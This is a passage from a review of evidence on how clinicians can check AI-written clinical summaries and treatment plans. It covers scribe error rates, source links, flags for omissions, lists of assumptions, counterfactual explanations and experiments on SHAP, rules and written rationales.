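*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Their clinicians received the transcript and a summary that included possible diagnoses. They did not receive AMIE's management plan, which is the hardest part to check, so the study tested the summary without it.

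Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the visits. For 16 of those visits, they had not had a chance to look at the material beforehand. For the other 44, they rated it helpful 75% of the time and somewhat harmful once. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to email the transcripts, and clinicians sometimes prepared for the same patient twice as a result. Several clinicians said in interviews that the summary let them spend the visit verifying information instead of collecting it. These opinions are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group and did not count the errors anyone caught.

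Independent doctors later compared AMIE's hidden plans with the clinicians' plans. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of the patient's record, a physical examination, and AMIE's summary.

*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger test, a US trial with the health care provider Included Health that will compare AI with standard practice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing. The announcement gives no details of what clinicians will see or whether they will review AI-written plans.

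### How often AI-written notes are wrong

The best recent count of errors comes from AI scribes, programs that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. These notes document a visit and do not propose treatment, so they are indirect evidence about treatment plans. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to search the resulting 565 notes for errors. It found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Excluding invented names and dates, which a connected record system would often have filled in, the figure was 24.8%. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of the 21 findings they checked, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 of theirs.

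Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In another consultation, a clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two products recorded the treatment as given.

The measured error rate depends heavily on how strict the checker is. When Fox and colleagues changed only the AI checker's instructions, the share of suspected errors it confirmed went from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled contained a failure, depending on the standard. A vendor's claim of a low error rate means little unless the vendor explains how it counted errors.

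### What a source link can catch

A source link takes the reader from a statement in the summary to the passage it is based on. g-AMIE's screen has a basic version of this, showing the whole transcript next to the note. Its reviewers consistently corrected the invented details they found in the note. The researchers did not test the screen without the transcript, so it is unclear how much the transcript helped.

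Links should be most useful for catching statements that have no source in the patient record. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists 11 cases of invented follow-up arrangements, including rheumatology and neurology appointments that were not in the original note. A link for such an appointment would lead nowhere or to an unrelated passage.

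Misquotations are also easy to see once someone opens the link. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the record had "moderate", an error that could push a doctor towards the wrong treatment.

Invented reasons are harder to catch. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an error in a summary of a simulated patient record. The summary attributed an increase in the patient's diabetes medication to worsening control. According to the full record, the doctor had raised the metformin dose because the patient was tolerating it, and the repeat blood test had not happened yet. Because the dose increase was real, a link would lead to a genuine entry, and a clinician who only confirmed that the entry existed would miss the mistake.

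Software can do some of this checking. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a program that splits a text into separate statements, retrieves related facts from the patient's record, and uses a language model to judge whether the record supports each statement. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the best version of an AI checker with access to the record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. But VeriFact treats the record as true, so it would approve a statement that repeats an error in the record.

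A link also cannot show that a fact is out of date. Two of the emergency department summaries gave an interim plan as the final one. Because the interim plan was in the notes, a link to it would have appeared to support the summary. The eGFR of 52 is the same kind of error.

Links also do little to help readers judge whether a plan is adequate. One g-AMIE note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, and the raters counted this as falling short of the expected standard. A plan can be inadequate even when every fact in the note has a correct source. Links don't reveal omissions either, because only statements in the note can have them.

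### Finding what a summary leaves out

Omissions may be more common than invented information. In the chart review evaluation, 10 physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries and reported missing information more often than invented information. Fox and colleagues cite earlier audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors. Their own figure was 23.1%, and they argue that differences in counting could explain the gap.

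Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built software that looks for both kinds of error. It puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on source sentences that seem important and are probably missing from the summary. A language model scores each sentence five times, and the software flags those whose average score crosses a threshold.

The researchers choose the threshold for red flags using a set of *n* summaries whose invented sentences they have already labelled. If *k* is the number of summaries with at least one invented sentence left unflagged, they use the setting with the fewest flags that satisfies

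(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.15.

With 350 labelled summaries, *k* can be at most 51. The added 1 in the numerator counts the next summary as a failure, which makes the rule slightly cautious. If new summaries resemble the labelled ones, the chance that a new summary contains an unflagged invention is at most 15% on average, though it may be higher for a particular patient.

On 46 documents that clinicians had also labelled, the red flags caught 73 of 83 invented sentences (88%). The blue flags caught 89% to 92% of omissions across five kinds of document, measured against another AI model's labels. But on the three kinds of document with the longest sources, the blue flags covered 62% to 72% of the source text, and a clinician who has to reread that much of a record gains little from having a summary.

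Three clinicians then completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the flags. They highlighted 50.4% of the omissions without flags. With flags, 79.0% were either highlighted by the clinician or flagged by the software. Reviews took about the same time on average, 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without.

The 79.0% figure counts an omission as covered even if the clinician ignored the flag. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, and that rise could be due to chance in so small a study. They highlighted about half of the omissions that the software had flagged. According to an automated check, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without flags. Clinicians also edited invented sentences at similar rates whether or not the software had flagged them. The software found many errors, but there is no good evidence yet that flagging them improved the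 finished summaries.

Programs that flag omissions also raise false alarms. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions that a different program had found in each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of these clinically meaningful, but both did for only 28.4%. A general-purpose language model used for comparison did worse, at 33.2% and 6.8%. Even with the better program, a clinician would dismiss many suggestions, and a colleague might dismiss different ones.

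All of these programs compare a summary with the record the software has, so none of them would catch the missing eGFR of 28 if the outside laboratory never sent it to the woman's clinic.

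## Lists of assumptions and missing information

An assumption in a treatment plan is something the plan depends on but the patient's record does not establish. A list of assumptions can show the clinician that the metformin plan depends on kidney function not having changed in eight months, even if the software never received the outside laboratory's eGFR of 28. The clinician then has a reason to look for a newer result or order a test.

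### Five kinds of assumption

| Kind | What it means | Metformin example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A recorded value may have changed | Her eGFR is still close to 52 |
| Missing data | The system cannot see a relevant fact | No other laboratory has a newer kidney result |
| Inferred fact | The system worked something out from other entries | She does not drink heavily, since no note mentions alcohol |
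| Default preference | The system filled in a usual choice | She is willing to take a tablet twice a day |
| Available resource | The plan needs a service, a person or money | The clinic can see her and test her blood in three months |

The clinician resolves each kind of item differently. A new blood test would show whether the old result of 52 still holds, but only a search of other providers' records would find the newer result of 28. The patient can answer questions about her drinking and her wishes, and the clinic's staff know whether an appointment is available. The kinds also overlap, because this plan relies on an old result and lacks the newer one, and the list entry for either could lead the clinician to the error.

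Inferred facts are easy to mistake for recorded ones. If a patient's notes don't mention alcohol, perhaps she doesn't drink, or perhaps nobody asked her. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) uses "reasoning from silence" to mean recognising that a gap in a patient's story may come from incomplete questioning.

### Conditions written by hand

Older guideline software needed people to write out a plan's conditions in advance. Asbru, a computer language for treatment plans, has six types of condition. *Asbru* (Miksch, Shahar and Johnson, 1997) illustrates the language with diabetes in pregnancy. The right-hand column applies the six types to metformin, using the thresholds on the US label.

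| Condition | What it does | Diabetes in pregnancy | Metformin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Must already hold for the plan to apply | Patient is female | Type 2 diabetes and an eGFR above 45 |
| Setup | Someone must bring it about before the plan starts | Patient has had a glucose tolerance test | Patient has had a recent eGFR test |
| Suspend | Pauses the plan | Blood glucose high for at least four days | Contrast scan, if the eGFR is between 30 and 60 |
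| Restart | Resumes a paused plan | Glucose normal or only slightly high | Stable kidney function 48 hours after the scan |
| Abort | Ends the plan as unsuitable | Diet cannot control the glucose | eGFR below 30 |
| Complete | Ends the plan as successful | Delivery of the baby | Glucose on target at the three-month check |

An Asbru plan can also state preferences and resources, for example that a certain lung infection calls for antibiotics and rules out surgery. Each condition can have a checking interval, such as every 24 hours, so the software keeps testing assumptions after treatment starts.

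The label doesn't specify how old a "recent" result can be, so the setup condition would have caught the metformin error only if its author had set a short enough age limit. Miksch and colleagues noted that guidelines are often ambiguous or incomplete and assume knowledge their users are supposed to have. Writing a guideline in Asbru requires settling these points, which is slow work.

*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) uses language models to turn guidelines from NICE, England's guideline body, into formal rules. In one example, a patient with pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice gets a CT scan, and the rule for further tests applies only if the scan has been done and the diagnosis is still unclear. A clinician can read and correct a rule like this before it is used in any patient's plan.

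### Asking a language model for its assumptions

For a plan written in prose, the simplest method is to prompt the model to list its assumptions. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) does this in stages for mathematics problems. The model first lists the minimum facts that a solution needs, without solving the problem, and labels each one as given, inferred or missing. A second step checks whether each fact has support. In the metformin plan, this method would label the eGFR of 52 as given because it is in the record. A medical version would need another label for facts that may be out of date.

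Models seldom state their assumptions unless asked. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), researchers asked language models to build software that predicts what will happen to people who go untreated. Such software works only under certain assumptions, such as that treated and untreated people are comparable once the recorded data are taken into account. In the health care task, an initial set of models named at least one such assumption in 5 of 180 otherwise sound answers (2.8%), and newer models did so in 17 of 150 (11.3%). But the rate varies a lot. In a child welfare task, Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of 30 answers. Writing a treatment plan is a different task, but the results suggest that developers should explicitly ask for a list of assumptions rather than rely on the model to include one.

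### Checking the plan against the record

A separate program can instead compare the plan's inputs with the record. To flag missing data, it needs a list of what each treatment requires and how old each item may be. For metformin, the program would look for an eGFR, its date, any planned contrast scan, and entries on alcohol and liver disease. It should distinguish "no liver disease" from a blank field. This check does not depend on the model's account of its own reasoning, but it covers only the items on the list.

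Programs can also look for contradictions. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) describes EHR-Inspector, which uses a language model to compare clinical notes with the record's tables of results and drugs. It could catch a note that describes normal kidneys when a table lists an eGFR of 28, if both are in the same record. The researchers tested it on a small number of notes from a research database, which may not contain the errors found in ordinary clinics.

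Error checkers can look better than they are. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of notes that differ by one sentence, only one of which contains an error, and concluded that the usual scores are misleading on such data. A checker that marked every note as faulty would find every planted error but be useless to a clinician, and scoring the two notes as a pair exposes this failure.

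### How often models overlook a gap

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the patient's or clinician's last message in 50 medical conversations and gave what was left to four models. A good answer would point out the gap, ask a question or express suitable doubt. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a confident answer in 8% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model, in 33%.

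AI judges from rival companies produced those figures and were probably too lenient. On a sample of 50 answers, four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The test was also imperfect. Of 33 shortened messages that Afrasyab examined, 14 were still answerable, and 24 were cut mid-word, an obvious clue that would not appear in a real record.

Deciding which data to ask for is a harder test. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds. The models had to request test results one at a time before committing to a diagnosis and treatment. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when they had to choose the long-term treatment.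 Several asked for only one or two items in that round and never saw genetic results that affect the choice of drugs. Models that gathered more data were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69), though more capable models may simply be better at both.

A scoring system for clinical reasoning rated 91% of the models' reasoning texts as high quality, while the average model scored 59% on treatment. A clinician who judged these plans by how well they read would have missed many unsupported ones. Newer models did better in the study, so current models may search more thoroughly.

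Two other results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which models did not become more cautious as the patient histories became less detailed. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added warnings about possible missing details to 500 exam questions, and accuracy hardly changed. But they had not removed any details, so keeping the same answer was often correct.

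### Whether the stated assumptions are the real ones

A model can also list assumptions that had little to do with its answer. Researchers test for this by changing or deleting a fact and seeing whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) applies the deletion test to clinical questions and warns that a model can answer correctly while citing facts that its answer does not depend on.

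*Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes how an older Claude model answered a medical exam question. The patient's living conditions and medical history affected the answer most, but the model's explanations frequently left both out. The explanations always mentioned the physical examination, which had almost no effect. This is only one question and an old model, but it shows how a clinician relying on a model's list could check the wrong facts.

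### What would change the plan

A more useful display may state what would change the plan, such as "an eGFR below 30 would rule out metformin". A supporting reason such as "her eGFR is 52" doesn't show how far the result could fall before metformin became unsafe, or that kidney function is the fact most worth rechecking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model can be good at explaining its present answer but bad at identifying where that answer would change, or the reverse.

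Some of these statements are about medicine, such as "An eGFR below 30 rules out metformin," which a clinician can check against the drug label. Others are about the model's own behavior, such as "I would not have recommended metformin if the eGFR had been below 30," and models often get these wrong.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on three prediction tasks. In one, the model predicted heart disease from a person's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and then had to change those values so that it would have given the opposite answer. The researchers fed the changed values back to the model in a fresh conversation. They also worked out the smallest change that would have been enough, and measured how far the model overshot it:

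excess distance = (size of the model's change) − (size of the smallest change that works).

The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data. The changes that OpenAI's o3 proposed always reversed its answer, but on heart disease they overshot by 0.50 on average. In the metformin case, this would be like saying that an eGFR of 5 would change the plan, which is true but doesn't help a clinician whose patient has an eGFR of 40. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, o3 overshot by very little, but only about 40% of its changes reversed the answer. Failing to reverse the answer is the more dangerous error, because a clinician could believe that a plan would change at a threshold where it wouldn't.

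These were 2024 and 2025 models, and imperfect explanations can still be informative. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people who read a model's explanations were better at predicting its answers to altered questions, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. For treatment plans, a more direct option is to rerun the system with a different eGFR and show what happens to the plan.

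### Long lists and missing items

Almost any plan depends on dozens of assumptions. The metformin plan depends on the pharmacy having stock, the laboratory having labelled the sample correctly and the patient taking the tablets. If a model lists them all, the clinician has to search for the one about kidney function. To prevent this, *Audit-of-Understanding* prompts the model to list only essential assumptions and forbids trivial or vague ones. A developer could also keep only the assumptions that would change the plan if they were false, and put those most likely to be false at the top. "Kidney function has not changed since the test eight months ago" would rank high because it is fairly likely to be false and would change the plan if it were.

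A short list can be worse than a long one if it omits the assumption that is false. Suppose that the display for the metformin plan lists "no contrast scan planned", "no heavy drinking" and "able to attend in three months". All three are true and worth checking, but a clinician who confirms them may feel that the plan is safe without having thought about the date of the eGFR. The model is also most likely to leave out whatever it did not account for when it wrote the plan, which is a good reason to combine its list with a separate check of the record.

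### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) proposes a more radical change to the display. He argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, and that explanations mostly justify that answer. In his alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, software would normally give no recommendation and would instead present the evidence for and against each option the person is considering. A clinician thinking about metformin would see the evidence for and against it, and could ask for the same about another drug.

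Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that allow time to explore. A complicated cancer case fits that description better than routine diabetes prescribing. A full treatment plan would also need evidence on many separate choices, which could mean a lot of reading. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) formalizes the idea as a network in which symptoms support or oppose diagnoses and diagnoses support or oppose treatments. Users can dispute the weight of any piece of evidence.

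Experiments have given mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked members of the public to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They calculated the weight of each piece of evidence *x* for an option *h* as

weight = log [ P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given any other option) ].

A feature's weight is positive if the feature is more common among, say, high-priced houses than among other houses, and negative if it is less common. People who saw the evidence for every option but no recommendation were more accurate than people who saw a recommendation with its evidence. They followed the system less when it was wrong, but were also slightly more likely to reject it when it was right. However, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that this approach did not improve decisions and took participants longer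 than having no AI or only a recommendation.

There is little evidence from clinicians. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed the development of software that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Three clinicians used it on nine infants during the project. Technical explanations did not satisfy them, but they came to trust the predictions once a simple graph let them compare the output with their own assessment. This is consistent with Miller's argument but does not test it, because the software did give a prediction and the clinicians saw it only after deciding on treatment.

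### The nearest test on treatment plans

No controlled study appears to have tested separately the effect of showing a list of assumptions with an AI-generated treatment plan. The closest is a large lung cancer experiment by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), reported in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. Their system, MCE, lists possible treatments along with what must be true before each can start, which unknowns could change the choice, and what to do if the first option fails.

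One patient was a 68-year-old whose cancer may have returned after surgery, and who also had scarred lungs and needed continuous oxygen. MCE put cautious local radiotherapy first. It listed open questions, including whether a biopsy would confirm the cancer and whether the lungs could tolerate radiation. If the answers were unfavourable, the plan moved to gentler treatment aimed at comfort. If they stayed unknown, the patient would get the more conservative option and be reassessed later.

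In the experiment, 250 physicians each wrote plans for nine cases, three without help, three with reference material and three with MCE. Senior specialists had written six requirements for each case, and AI judges scored how fully each plan met them, from 0 to 100. Plans averaged 53.4 without help, 61.1 with the reference material and 66.3 with MCE. The gap of about 5 points between MCE and the reference material is the better estimate of what the format adds, because both drew on the same body of knowledge. The largest gains were in naming alternative treatments and the conditions for using or abandoning them.

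Plans score higher for mentioning such conditions, which MCE prompts physicians to do, so some improvement was likely even if the physicians' judgement stayed the same. The scores did agree moderately well with two surgeons' ratings of whether plans were acceptable (a correlation of 0.67). However, when the researchers deleted relevant content from some texts, the score fell in only 20 of 36 cases and rose in 15, so it detects omissions poorly. MCE runs on MedGPT, a model from Medlinker, where several of the researchers work.

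MCE's own lists also had faults. At least one of three AI judges flagged a contradiction, a wrongly connected condition or an omission in 12 of 40 outputs. The researchers did not measure workload or record which parts of the display physicians read or rejected. They also left it to later studies to test whether physicians pass on the system's mistakes, so the experiment cannot show whether physicians would notice a false assumption.

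## Reasons given for a recommendation

A clinician who has checked the facts and assumptions behind a treatment plan still has to judge whether the recommendation follows from them. Explanations address this question, and the main types are feature attributions, clinical rules that match the patient, and written rationales. The woman's eGFR of 52 could appear in any of them as a reason to start metformin, but software produces each type differently, and some reveal more about the model than others.

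### Feature attribution

A feature attribution divides a model's output among the patient data that went into it. Many methods use Shapley values, a way from game theory to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP is a common version in medical software.

Suppose a simple model scores how suitable metformin is for a patient, from 0 to 1, using only blood glucose and eGFR. To find out how much each result contributed to the woman's score, the software runs the model with one or both results replaced by typical values:

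| Results the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Typical values only | 0.40 |
| Her high glucose, typical eGFR | 0.60 |
| Typical glucose, her eGFR of 52 | 0.50 |
| Both of her results | 0.90 |

Glucose raises the score by 0.20 if the software adds it first (from 0.40 to 0.60) and by 0.40 if the software adds it second (from 0.50 to 0.90). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.30. The eGFR adds either 0.10 or 0.30, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two Shapley values add up to 0.50, the gap between the woman's score and a typical patient's.

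With more features, the software averages over every order in which it could add them:

Shapley value = average over all orders of (score just after adding the feature − score just before).

Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so in practice the software estimates the average from a sample.

The average can hide how features work together. In the example, glucose alone adds 0.20 and eGFR alone adds 0.10, but both together add 0.50. Ordinary Shapley values split the extra 0.20 equally between them. A variant, the Shapley Taylor interaction index, lists the extra 0.20 separately. This is useful in dosing, where, for example, a high glucose reading after lunch means something different if the patient's lunchtime insulin has just been halved.

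A Shapley value shows how far a piece of data moved this model's output, but not whether the model was right to give the data that weight. It also covers only data the model received. The display for the metformin plan would show 0.20 for the eGFR whether the result was a week or eight months old.

### Clinical rules

A rule-based explanation starts from medical knowledge instead of the model. Experts write a list of rules, and the software shows the ones that match both the patient and the recommended treatment. For the woman, one rule from the US label would be that kidney function does not rule out starting metformin if the eGFR is above 45. A clinician can quickly check this against the label.

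However, the rule does not show how the model arrived at metformin, and it would appear even if the model had recommended the drug because of a quirk in its training data. If the software displays only rules that favour the recommendation, the clinician may also not see a contraindication that matches the patient just as well.

Other software derives its rules from the model's behaviour. A method called Anchors searches for a short condition, such as "eGFR above 50 and high glucose", under which the model nearly always gives the same output. A rule like this describes the model's behaviour, but that behaviour may still be medically unsound.

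In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular staff compared SHAP, Anchors and counterfactuals (descriptions of what would have changed the output) in a prototype warning system for heart failure. They liked SHAP best but found no single method sufficient, and preferred a layered display that combined all three. The study also warns against using counterfactuals to choose treatment without medical constraints. A model's risk score might fall if a measurement were different, but changing that measurement wouldn't necessarily help the patient.

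### Written rationales

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. Whether an explanation can be faithful depends partly on how the software produces it.

If a model gives its answer first and its reasons afterwards, the reasons cannot have influenced the answer. They may correctly describe how the model reached it, or they may be a plausible argument for a choice the model made on other grounds. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its steps before the final answer, so the steps can affect it. The text may still omit something important. For example, Claude's explanations of a medical exam question often left out the facts that had most affected its answer.

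Some software uses one model to make a prediction and another to write the rationale. The rationale is then an argument for the prediction and does not show how the first model reached it.

Readers tend to prefer sentences to charts. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested feature-based explanations on members of the public and medical students and found that format often affected their trust and sense of understanding more than content did. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) found that clinicians accepted more of a system's advice when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP values. Accepting more advice is an improvement only if the advice is right, so experiments that include deliberately wrong advice are more informative.

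### Antidepressant choice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation from a simulated AI system. The researchers deliberately made a third of the recommendations wrong. In one case, the system recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although it is a poor choice for such patients according to guidelines.

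Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each case as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose, so a score of 0.357 does not mean the clinician was right 35.7% of the time.

Some recommendations came with no reasons, and others with one of three types of explanation. The feature-based explanation highlighted four aspects of the patient's history. The rule-based explanation showed prescribing rules from two specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The placebo explanation was only a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.

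| Display | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based reasons | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Clinical rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice and 0.299 on average with wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, they scored 0.298 if it came without reasons and 0.262 if it came with feature-based reasons. The 0.262 score was significantly lower than the score without advice, but not significantly lower than the 0.298, so chance could explain that difference. The result therefore doesn't establish that feature attributions do harm, although people often cite it as evidence that they do.

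The scores for clinical rules are also inconclusive. Clinicians who saw rules next to wrong advice did best of the four groups, which makes sense because the rules included contraindications that could have exposed the error. But again the differences between explanations were not significant.

Correct advice barely helped clinicians, whatever came with it. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 on its own, while clinicians using it averaged 0.356. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians couldn't learn how much to trust any one model. In a clinic, they would have time to learn this and might rely on the advice more.

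### Doses for sepsis

Sepsis dosing is a harder case because doctors do not agree on the best dose. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions, without judging whether the new doses were better. They gave 86 intensive care doctors records of patients with sepsis and asked for hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, a doctor saw the record alone, with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, with the dose recommended by a system called AI Clinician, or with that dose and reasons for it.

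AI Clinician's recommendations shifted doctors' fluid doses from what they prescribed without help by an average of 90 ml an hour when no reasons were given and 85 ml an hour when they were. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both conditions. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case with or without reasons. They rated the reasons around 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and the ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed the advice.

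The reasons shown in this study were an unusual kind of feature attribution. AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups using more than 40 measurements, and recommends doses for each group. The display listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. It showed why the system considered the patient typical of the group, but not why patients in that group should get a particular dose. A measurement could top the list without being relevant to treatment. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible, so a better explanation might have had more effect.

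The same team then looked at whether doctors turn to reasons when the advice seems dangerous. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), 19 intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulated ward. Each went through six cases, four with safe AI advice and two with extreme under- or overdoses. A large screen showed the advice surrounded by four explanations:

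- how much better the system rated its dose than the alternatives
- how it expected the change in dose to affect the patient's risk of death
- the five most influential measurements
- the three past cases that had most influenced its training

Physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation. They fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, which was not a significant difference. So the physicians noticed a problem with the unsafe advice, but there is no sign that they used the explanations to identify it.

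This is weak evidence against explanations. With 19 participants, the study was too small to detect a modest difference in how long physicians looked at the explanations. These were also identical for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so they contained nothing that would have helped physicians spot the unsafe dose.

### Insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable treatment result. The researchers used the Shapley Taylor index to show how input features, and interactions between them, contributed to the doses recommended by an insulin-dosing model. Eight clinicians set doses for 40 real cases in three rounds at least a week apart, first without help, then with the model's dose, and finally with the dose and the reasons for it. Three specialists had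 agreed on a reference dose for each case.

| Round | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Model's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and reasons | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Errors were significantly smaller with the dose and reasons than with no help, but not significantly smaller than with the dose alone. Most of the improvement was among the four clinicians with one to three years of experience. Everyone saw the same cases and went through the conditions in the same order, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

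He and colleagues also tested deliberately bad reasons by keeping the model's dose in ten cases but shuffling the explanation so that it attributed the dose to the wrong data. The benefit of the reasons shrank or reversed, particularly for junior clinicians. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it does not show how much worse the clinicians' doses became. Still, the result suggests that these clinicians were reading the reasons, because if merely having an explanation had reassured them, that effect would have survived the shuffling.

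The way the researchers improved the explanations could hide faults in the dosing model. Their software fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour, and they added penalties for anything that contradicts medical knowledge, such as a rise in blood glucose lowering the insulin dose. Specialists then judged 74.3% of the items in the explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the penalties changed only the explanations, so if the model did cut insulin when glucose rose, the improved explanation might not show it. The specialists' ratings measured how well the explanations agreed with doctors, not how faithfully they described the model.

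Evidence beyond these treatment studies is also mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Two experiments on diagnosis

None of the treatment experiments above tested rationales written by a language model. The closest evidence comes from two large experiments on diagnosis, published in 2026, whose results appear to conflict.

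In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a step-by-step (chain-of-thought) rationale. Radiologists with the step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the brief answer.

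For *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Without AI help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw the AI's prediction and a confidence score, but by only 17.7 points when they also saw a written rationale. The other displays tested were heatmaps and similar images. These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

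| | Spitzer and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Radiologists | Primary care physicians |
| Material | Case description and scans | Photograph |
| Source of the diagnosis | GPT-4 | Image classifier |
| Source of the rationale | GPT-4, in the same answer | GPT-4V, a separate model |
| Effect of the rationale compared with plainer output | +7.2 points | −8.1 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.3 to 14.2 | −20.7 to 4.4 |

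The conflict is weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues' result was not statistically significant, and the two confidence intervals overlap. A true benefit of 0.3 to 4.4 points would be compatible with both experiments.

More accurate advice may explain part of the 7.2-point gain. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it answered briefly. If radiologists simply followed its advice, that difference could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of accuracy from that of the step-by-step explanation. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When they kept only the cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong, the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect. This second test may have been too strict, because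 it left out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference.

The brief answer also gave some reasons. It averaged 63 words and often paraphrased the case, while the step-by-step text averaged 189 words. The experiment therefore compared a long explanation with a very short one.

### Possible causes of the difference

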